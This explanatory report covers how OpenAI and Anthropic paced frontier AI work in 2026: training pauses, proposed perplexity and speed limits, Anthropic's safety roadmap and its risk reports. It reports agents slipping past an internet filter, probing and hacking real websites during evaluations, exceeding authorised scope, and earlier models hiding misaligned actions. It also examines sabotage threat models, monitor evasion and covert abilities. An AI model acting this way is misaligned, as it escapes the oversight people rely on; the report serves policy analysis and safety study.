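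On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. According to *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and the evidence about Astra, so the Critical threshold was only part of the cause.

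Anthropic took similar steps that summer after its models breached real systems during evaluations. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold that could have prompted a pause.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) instead linked the decision to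 incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both reports attribute the pause to what agents did, and neither cites a newly crossed threshold.

A few days later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That behaviour was the reported reason, but the cybersecurity threshold may have played a part, because OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a Critical model is released. By late November, OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, so work on GPT-6.1's successors had continued.

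Anthropic's largest delay is also the hardest to connect to a threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that Anthropic acted proactively, not in response to a security incident or a credible concern about one. The company wanted to improve security and alignment before starting. It had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to work on these problems, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

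Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Anthropic would also extend the training delay if it had not made enough progress by January.

Anthropic announced the delay 20 days after declaring its automated research threshold met, but its policy did not necessarily require a delay. For Appendix A to require one, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were careful. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to claim. The delay fits the policy's general statement about considering a pause better than any of its specific commitments.

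OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions weaken the claim that only a binding promise will make a company slow down. But neither company gave outsiders a say in when work could resume, and the steps with a known length lasted weeks. The year's events also offer little evidence about how rivals respond. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases fit Anthropic's argument that competitors would carry on, but they came before Anthropic announced its delay and don't show that the delay made Google any less careful.

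### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

If Alder and Birch agree to stop at the same point, neither loses ground to the other. OpenAI's November proposal tries to find such a point using perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepts that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify that.

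A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score it, researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average the results over the text. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's score of 0.91 is what a model would get if it always gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. The window from 0.70 to 0.68, where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, corresponds to about 50%.

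Pachocki worries that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he also expects models in the new window to be harder to audit and more aware that they are being tested. He thinks one milestone that could justify going past the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He would also like developers to have shared methods for evaluating such models and attacking their safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models.

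Pachocki concedes that developers' scores are hard to compare, do not correspond to any particular task, and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible score. It cannot be zero, because no model could predict every token in ordinary text with certainty.

Successive limits would be hard to choose because the minimum is unknown. If it were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would halve its distance from the minimum, and so would one that improved from 0.70 to 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so developers could not safely space the limits at equal intervals.

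A more immediate problem, Davidmanheim points out, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, and the second model appears to have reached the danger window. Developers could remove this distortion by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

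A more serious objection is that models also improve after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI gave similar scores to GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed most of that progress. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a measurement artefact.

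Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. The analysis covered open reasoning models, which anyone can download, and measured them with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result carries over so directly, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

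Even so, perplexity may be a better basis for a limit than computing power. In personal comments quoted by thezvi, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would not account for those gains, but a perplexity limit would if they improved pretraining. The larger problem is enforcement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The report mentioned no response from other AI companies.

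### Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit

Amodei (2026) had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he suggested checkpoints where a model that reached a given capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. He also thought governments might have to grant limited antitrust exemptions so that competitors could cooperate on safety. Pachocki's shared limit might need a similar exemption, since competitors would have to agree on how far to develop their products.

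In Part 2, published eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In his view, authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he writes, "we would stop". He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development.

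Under this last part, La Nación reports, regulators could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. This looks much like the threshold-based policy that Anthropic abandoned in February, except that a regulator would enforce it on every company. Dropping the old policy and supporting this one are consistent if the old policy's problem was that it bound only Anthropic. Amodei's essay also partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the company wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation.

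Unlike a threshold, the speed limit would set a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has introduced an experimental 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod slowing the reaction in a nuclear reactor, because the wait gives people time to study each model before it speeds up the development of its successor.

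Suppose each new model could build its successor in 30 days. Without a wait, a company could get through about twelve generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to about three. If building a successor took only one day, the 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year. The rule therefore matters more as AI development speeds up. Applying it doesn't require agreement on how capable a model is, though someone must still decide which models advance the frontier. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

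Pachocki's limit could stop development at a chosen level. Amodei's wait between models would only slow development, because a company could keep building more powerful models as long as it waited each time. Amodei therefore pairs the wait with the power to block models that lack adequate safeguards.

That power also worries critics. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi has almost the opposite complaint, that even the best safety practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are "woefully inadequate".

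An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says US frontier models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so repeated 90-day waits could use up that lead within a few generations if China did not slow down too. The US would keep some of its lead if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and algorithms, as the AI Futures Project argues. In September, Amodei called for coordination with China, but warned that any agreement with an authoritarian government would have to deal with the risk of secret violations.

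## Writing a safety roadmap and grading progress

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for improving its security, alignment work, safeguards against misuse and policy proposals. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to report whether it achieves the goals, to set new ones when it does, and to keep past versions online. Its Risk Reports must also cover missed goals and changes to the list.

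Anthropic shares the full Roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It removes some details from the public version to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Outside readers can therefore see the goals but can't compare a published result with everything the company set out to do.

Anthropic can change a goal at any time. It promises only to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious because it could not achieve them. It can still lower a goal for a better reason, such as new evidence about a threat, but outsiders mostly have to trust its explanation.

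### The current goals

Anthropic (2026) last revised the list on 19 October, and all five of its goals were still open in late November.

| Area | Goal and due date | What Anthropic aims to have done | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "Leveling up across the board", 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements | Extended in October to data centres and platform security |
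| Safeguards | Automated attack investigations, 1 January 2027 | A system that investigates misuse effectively with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some products | Open since February |
| Security and alignment | "Eyes on everything", 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats | Open since February |
| Policy | Embedded evaluators, 15 December 2026 | A published proposal on how governments can support their funding, access and independence | Added in October |
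| Policy | Pace of AI development, 15 January 2027 | A published proposal, or an explanation of why there isn't one | Added in October |
| Alignment | None | None | Anthropic retired its only alignment goal in October |

Anthropic says it has the security goal because security depends on the weakest link, but the test for meeting the goal doesn't fit that reason well. If the list had 50 improvements and a strong majority meant 80%, the company could meet the goal with ten weak links left. It would be safer to name the improvements that staff may not skip, at least in the version that employees and the board see.

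Anthropic can meet the last policy goal without proposing anything, as long as it explains why. It seems likely to propose something, since Amodei has already outlined a speed limit.

The January dates may also be too late. Anthropic had expected to achieve most of its goals before AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. It declared on 10 November that this threshold had been met, when the record-keeping goal was still unmet and no alignment goal was in place. But the finding relied partly on future models, so the company may still have some time to catch up.

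### What happened to the earlier goals

The first Roadmap, in February 2026, had eight goals. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two. One was to start one to three "moonshot" projects, which are unconventional attempts to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic started two. The other goal was to write an internal report on data retention. Anthropic offers many customers a "zero data retention" policy, which protects their sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Staff finished the report on 29 March, three days before it was due.

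These were easy goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which preserves the original wording, shows that the company was "highly confident" of completing both. The company had also planned to use the data report as a starting point for further goals, but on 5 May it decided not to set any. It said it had begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff. That may be true, but outsiders no longer had a deadline to check progress against.

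#### The moonshot projects

For the first project, Anthropic's staff planned to build a small prototype of the company's main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. They were to list the components they needed and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that the same people could work on the broader security goal. Anthropic expected that work to do more for safety, and after early discussions it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

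The reason is plausible, but anyone who read only the revised goal would miss a delay of four and a half months. Anthropic (2026) also mistakenly gave one of the new dates as 15 September in the May version of the Roadmap, and corrected it on 29 July.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. Staff had listed the controls they needed, begun putting them into production, and built test environments to measure how much the extra security would slow people down. They had largely left out physical security, which the original plan for the prototype included. Anthropic now planned to run models in isolated environments soon, so the work seems to have made it more optimistic than it was in May.

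The second project was a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to alter a model secretly. Anthropic built a working prototype by the September deadline. During this work, it began signing all the text its models produce internally, which caught one harmless fault.

#### The policy and red-teaming goals

Anthropic set a goal of publishing ambitious policy proposals by 1 July. On 8 July, it said that its Advanced AI Framework, dated June, had met the goal. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anyone can confirm that the proposals exist, but whether they are ambitious is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic itself judged whether they met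 the goal.

The clearest success was in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic aimed to match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, and it met this goal almost three months early. It had expressed only "moderate confidence" in the goal because this was a research problem.

Staff built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounties, using three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

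Comparing the system with the best submission is a reasonable way to measure what a crowd can do on a given question. It doesn't show whether the system found as many different jailbreaks as the crowd, which also matters to a company trying to block them all. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic has promised a longer account.

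#### The alignment goal

The alignment goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October with part of the work undone. Anthropic had promised to keep the public version of Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, in line with the version used in training. It had also promised to check its training data against the Constitution, assess each major model's behaviour, and test those assessments thoroughly.

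Anthropic had already reworded the first promise in July. It called the change a clarification, but the new wording gave it more time. The February version gave the company 90 days to update the public Constitution after a relevant internal change. Now the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version, whether to staff or to the public. If training and deploying that model took four months, Anthropic could publish the change seven months after making it instead of three.

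By October, Anthropic had kept the Constitution up to date and included interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings, in its assessments. It had checked a sample of its training data but stopped checking routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also tested its alignment arguments using models deliberately trained to misbehave, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

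Anthropic admitted this honestly, and dropping a check that finds nothing new can be sensible. But it labelled the goal "retired" when "partly missed" would have been more accurate. It says it will consider which alignment goals work best and publish more later, without giving a date.

### How a public goal is supposed to work

Suppose a security team wants to record every important step in AI development. It needs engineers across the company to change their tools, and most of those engineers have product deadlines. The security work slips if it has no deadline of its own. Once the company has published a goal, the team can ask for people and money by arguing that the company will otherwise have to admit publicly that it missed the goal.

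The goal has to be hard enough to prompt work that would not happen otherwise, but realistic enough that staff do not give up on it, as they largely did with the old ASL-4 requirements. Williams and Freund think the Roadmap also helps outsiders judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic.

The red-teaming result fits this account best, since the goal was difficult and Anthropic reached it early. But researchers may already have been close to a solution, and we don't know how quickly they would have worked without a published target. The change to the moonshot deadline is less encouraging, because Anthropic sped up one safety goal by taking people from another, whereas the hope was that public goals would draw people from commercial work.

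The main objection is that Anthropic sets the goals, decides whether it has met them and can carry on if it hasn't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as a whole as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also thinks the goals linked to automated research would not address its central danger, which is AI that rapidly makes itself more capable. Better records and red-teaming help against thieves, saboteurs and misuse, but they do little to prepare a company for that danger. If he is right, Anthropic could meet every goal on time and still be unprepared for it.

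Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals, which they think would cost relatively little. For instance, it could promise to keep 20 engineers on the record-keeping goal until they finish. Outsiders could then ask about staffing months before the deadline, and managers would find it harder to move those engineers to a product launch. A staffing promise can't guarantee a good result, so it should be paired with a test of the result. Anthropic made a large investment when it moved more than 100 employees to security and alignment work, but it had not promised to do so in advance.

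### Writing a goal that can be graded

A reader can judge a goal by its deadline, the result outsiders will be able to observe, the person responsible, and the consequence of missing it. The red-teaming goal does well on the first two because it had a date and a comparison it could have failed. Anthropic's archive lists no owner for any goal and no consequence for missing one. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the whole policy, including whether it has enough resources, but readers still can't tell who was responsible for finishing the alignment tests.

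Part of the alignment goal shows what vague wording can do. Anthropic wrote that it would "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments", probably by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models. When it later did less than it had intended, outsiders had no way to tell how much less. A version they could grade might read:

> By 1 October 2026, a team that did not design our alignment assessment will train ten models with hidden harmful goals and five without. Assessors will examine all fifteen without knowing which are which. They will identify at least eight of the ten harmful models and wrongly flag at most one of the other five. The head of alignment is responsible for this goal. We will publish the result by 15 October, whatever it is. If the assessors fail, we will not use this assessment as evidence that a new model is safe until they pass a repeat test with new models.

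The numbers are invented, but they make the test hard to pass by luck. Someone guessing at random would identify at least eight of the ten harmful models about 5.5% of the time, wrongly flag at most one of the other five about 19% of the time, and do both about 1% of the time.

The rewritten goal also has a date for publishing the result. Anthropic's alignment goal was due on 1 October, but the public did not learn what had happened to it until 19 October, and the policy sets no deadline for such updates.

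A precise goal can still be a poor one. The team might train models whose hidden objectives are too easy to find, or the assessors might get good at spotting artificial misalignment but miss accidental misalignment. Precise wording can also commit staff to work that turns out to be useless, as Anthropic concluded about its routine check of training data. A company can reserve the right to end such work early, provided it publishes the evidence and still counts the original goal as unmet.

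### Scoring the whole list

A company's overall score depends heavily on how it counts goals it changed. Suppose a company sets ten goals, meets six on time, finishes two late and rewrites two because they were proving too hard.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Goals met on time, out of the original ten | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| The same, leaving out the two rewritten goals | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Late goals also counted as met, out of the original ten | 8 of 10, or 80% |
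| Late goals counted as met, and rewritten goals left out | 8 of 8, or 100% |

The company has done the same work in every row. The 60% figure is the best starting point because the company cannot raise it by changing its goals afterwards. The company may still have had good reasons for the two changes, so it should list those changes separately, with the old wording, the new wording and the explanation. Anthropic's archive provides most of this information, and outsiders would have found the changes described above much harder to trace without the archive.

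By 19 October, Anthropic had completed four of its eight original goals and retired one. The other three were not yet due. Its completion rate was therefore 80% of the five closed goals, or 100% without the retired one. Both figures overstate its progress somewhat, because they give an internal report on data retention as much weight as a red-teaming system that outperformed a crowd of human testers. The three goals still open from February are all large, so they will be a better test of whether the Roadmap helps Anthropic finish difficult work.

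Anthropic hopes other developers will publish similar goals, as do Williams and Freund, who implied in March 2026 that none had yet done so. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are not lists of dated improvements that the companies promise to grade in public. It is unclear whether any other developer has published such a list since March.

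## Writing and reading a risk report

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its relevant models as of one date and assess how much danger remains after safeguards, whereas a system card describes one model at its release. For example, a system card might show that a model is good at biology. To judge the risk, Anthropic also has to consider who might misuse that ability, how often its classifiers would stop them, and how easily someone could steal the model.

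Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) was about 100 pages long. The second, published on 14 August, was 186 pages. Editions can be at most six months apart, so the third is due by mid-February 2027.

### What goes into a report

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets a coverage date for a risk report up to 30 days before publication. The report must include every model available to the public on that date. It must also include internal models if Anthropic has found that they could pose misalignment or research risks well beyond those in an earlier report. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

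Anthropic used the full 30 days for its August report, which had a coverage date of 15 July. It released Claude Opus 5 between that date and publication, so the report did not cover the company's newest public model when it came out. If Anthropic publishes the next report six months later, readers will by then be relying on information that is seven months old.

| Part of the report | What Anthropic must provide |
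|---|---|
| Facts | How it chose its threat models, what it knows about each model's abilities and behaviour, and which safeguards it had in place |
| Judgement | The risk left after safeguards, whether models have crossed any thresholds, and whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Plans | How it will keep monitoring and reducing the risk |
| Review of the past | Changes to safeguards, decisions to use models internally, and missed or altered Roadmap goals |

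The review of past decisions is unusually demanding. If Anthropic started using an in-scope model internally between reports, it must explain how it decided to do so and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

The judgement about benefits can be much less detailed. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do useful things. It described those benefits, which include making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI, in about four pages. The determination took less than a page, which left little room to explain how much risk the benefits could justify.

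Between editions of its risk report, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card can count as an earlier public analysis. The 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models also applies between editions.

A Risk Report's authors collect criticism from colleagues, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see it before they approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

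#### Redactions

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full text of a Risk Report. All staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public may receive a more heavily redacted one. Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic changed this because it wanted to share some highly sensitive information more narrowly as the company grew.

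The company can redact material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and the policy allows other reasons. It must disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. In the February report, it redacted a whole appendix, including its title.

Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. By this standard, a missing estimate may matter more than a missing appendix if more of the argument depends on it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, and employees with the full text can raise concerns.

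### How sabotage reports led to this format

Anthropic first tried the format on a single danger, misaligned models. Its 2025 policy required it to address this danger once a model could automate entry-level AI research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report in October 2025 as practice, before any model had reached that point. They examined whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

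An internal team and METR reviewed the pilot and could see the redacted passages. Anthropic (2025) had removed text that might help people misuse its models or was too commercially sensitive to publish, and it asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. The pilot mostly used evidence from before 20 August, about ten weeks before publication, so the current 30-day limit is much tighter.

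Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found its evidence generally clear. Anthropic's first Risk Report reused much of that report's structure for its section on sabotage, and added sections on automated research and on non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons.

The new sections were less developed. Sabotage took up 45 pages, non-novel weapons 17, novel weapons 7 and automated research 5. A short section can still make a good argument, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating for automated research.

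### Following one threat to its rating

The sabotage section shows most clearly how Anthropic gets from evidence to a rating. It starts by describing the harm that a model with wide access inside a company or government might do, such as distorting safety research, planting vulnerabilities in software or manipulating decisions. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. It considers such sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex work and people check them closely, but "highly plausible" if models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

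Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data, sometimes without a person involved. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not always reliably. Citing alignment tests and experience with earlier models, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals. It also argued that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate those tests. Anthropic's safeguards included monitoring staff use of Claude Code (its coding tool), checking proposed code changes and restricting access to sensitive systems. The company rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

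Anthropic made the argument more formal in August, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It broke the risk into the chance that a model is misaligned, the harm expected if it is, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It did this separately for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones.

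The most important assumption is that the models lack strong covert abilities, meaning they are unlikely to be able to deliberately get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that they do poorly in tests of hidden reasoning, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

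Anthropic relies on this assumption twice, to argue that a clean test result is good evidence that a model is safe and that monitoring would probably catch a model that isn't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. Tests would expose the goal 95% of the time if the model's covert abilities are weak, but only 20% of the time if they are strong. A model with the goal makes five attempts at sabotage, and monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each attempt if the model's covert abilities are weak, but only a 5% chance if they are strong.

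| | Weak covert abilities | Strong covert abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden goal after clean tests | 0.55% | 8.2% |
| Chance that monitoring misses all five attempts | 3.1% | 77% |
| Chance of undetected sabotage | 0.017% | 6.3% |

A reader who still sees a 5% chance that the model has strong covert abilities would put the overall chance of undetected sabotage at about 0.33%. Roughly 95% of that risk comes from the case where the model has those abilities, contrary to Anthropic's assumption. Better evidence about whether it has them might therefore change the estimate a lot, while improved monitoring of models that can't hide would barely affect it.

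That evidence is hard to get because a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in tests. thezvi thinks Anthropic's assumption is probably true for now, but he is less convinced that the company would notice misbehaviour. He points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. The failure happened in evaluations, so it doesn't directly test how well Anthropic monitors ordinary internal use, but it is a good reason to want proof that the monitoring works.

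Another disclosure in the August report bears on the same assumption. According to thezvi, Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training "quite a lot". If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning while doing something else. A reader should reconsider the main argument in light of disclosures like this, even if they appear many pages later. thezvi complains that Anthropic sometimes concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

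He also disputes Anthropic's claim that its eight routes to harm are sufficient. The routes range from a model holding back effort on safety research to a model copying itself out of the company. If Anthropic chose eight dangers and then worked out how to deal with each, its success is little evidence that it could deal with a danger it failed to anticipate.

Anthropic's claims about these routes would have supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it was more uncertain than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also cited recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi objected to the argument but thought "low" was the right rating.

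### What changed between February and August

| Threat | February 2026, original version | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Non-novel weapons | Very low but not negligible | February rating corrected to low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Apparently still low |

The table may exaggerate the change for automated research. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as staying at "low", but the original February report gave it as "very low". In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version of that section, which might explain the difference. METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision, and recommended reading the review of the original. Comparisons between editions therefore depend on which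 version is used.

The novel weapons rating is also hard to compare across editions because Anthropic changed the threat it covers, so "low" can describe a different risk in each. In February, Anthropic was concerned about weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, its policy covered weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19, but only where a model replaced scarce human expertise.

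Anthropic also updated its view of misalignment between the two reports, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. The company had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", but judged it higher than for previous models, which the rating alone doesn't show.

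#### Models that only staff could use

In February, Anthropic focused on Opus 4.6, its most capable model and the one its staff used most. It also assessed a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests.

The August report introduced two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but its staff used it heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*.

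The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. thezvi notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work. The second result matters more for the risk from automated research, so a reader who looked only at the general index would probably underestimate the model.

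#### The missing classifiers

Anthropic made its most serious correction to the section on non-novel weapons. For eleven months, it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, which listed these classifiers among its main protections. After discovering it, Anthropic raised the February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

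The number of exchanges doesn't show how many were dangerous, and contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous customers. But Anthropic had based a published rating partly on a safeguard that wasn't running for a large group of users. Companies that describe a safeguard should therefore also say how much of their traffic it covered, which users it missed and how they checked.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the mistake. thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. These included training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

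### Comparing Risk Reports with safety cases

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model for coding for 90 days. A very short safety case might read:

- Claim: the chance that the model secretly weakens our safety research during those 90 days is below 0.1%.
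- Argument: the model would have to make at least three harmful changes to our code, and our monitor checks every change and would catch at least one.
- Evidence: in a trial, the monitor checked every change and caught 190 of 200 acts of sabotage by a model we had trained to hide them.

The monitor missed 5% of the planted sabotage. If misses are independent, it would miss three harmful changes in a row only about 0.01% of the time, well below the limit. But the misses may have a common cause, such as a programming language the monitor handles badly, and the model might make all three changes in that language. Critics can challenge the assumption of independence, and the company can test it next.

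Anthropic's August section on misalignment comes close to this format, with a conclusion, eight numbered claims and evidence for each. The main difference is that a safety case should come before a decision and show whether the system meets a limit for a particular use, while a Risk Report mostly covers models already in use and gives a rating and an overall judgement about benefits.

A Risk Report covers the whole company, so it is more likely than a safety case for one model to reveal a fault that affects many models, such as the missing classifiers, though Anthropic's review didn't find that fault until August. A developer could use safety cases to approve individual uses and a Risk Report to check whether those approvals still make sense together.

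OpenAI reviews a model's safety before staff use it and again before public release. Its September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would move the safety argument much earlier, so that it applies during reinforcement learning.

A good case would need a different claim at each stage. During training, the company might have to show that the model cannot reach outside systems. Before staff use the model, it would need evidence that the model won't abuse access to code and internal documents. Before public release, it would also have to show that the model can withstand malicious users. Evidence from one stage may not be enough for the next, because the model has gained tools, access or new users.

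OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A safety case that relies on a model as a defender must show that the defender will report misconduct by a model that may be very similar to it. Anthropic faces much the same problem when it assumes that its models lack strong covert abilities.

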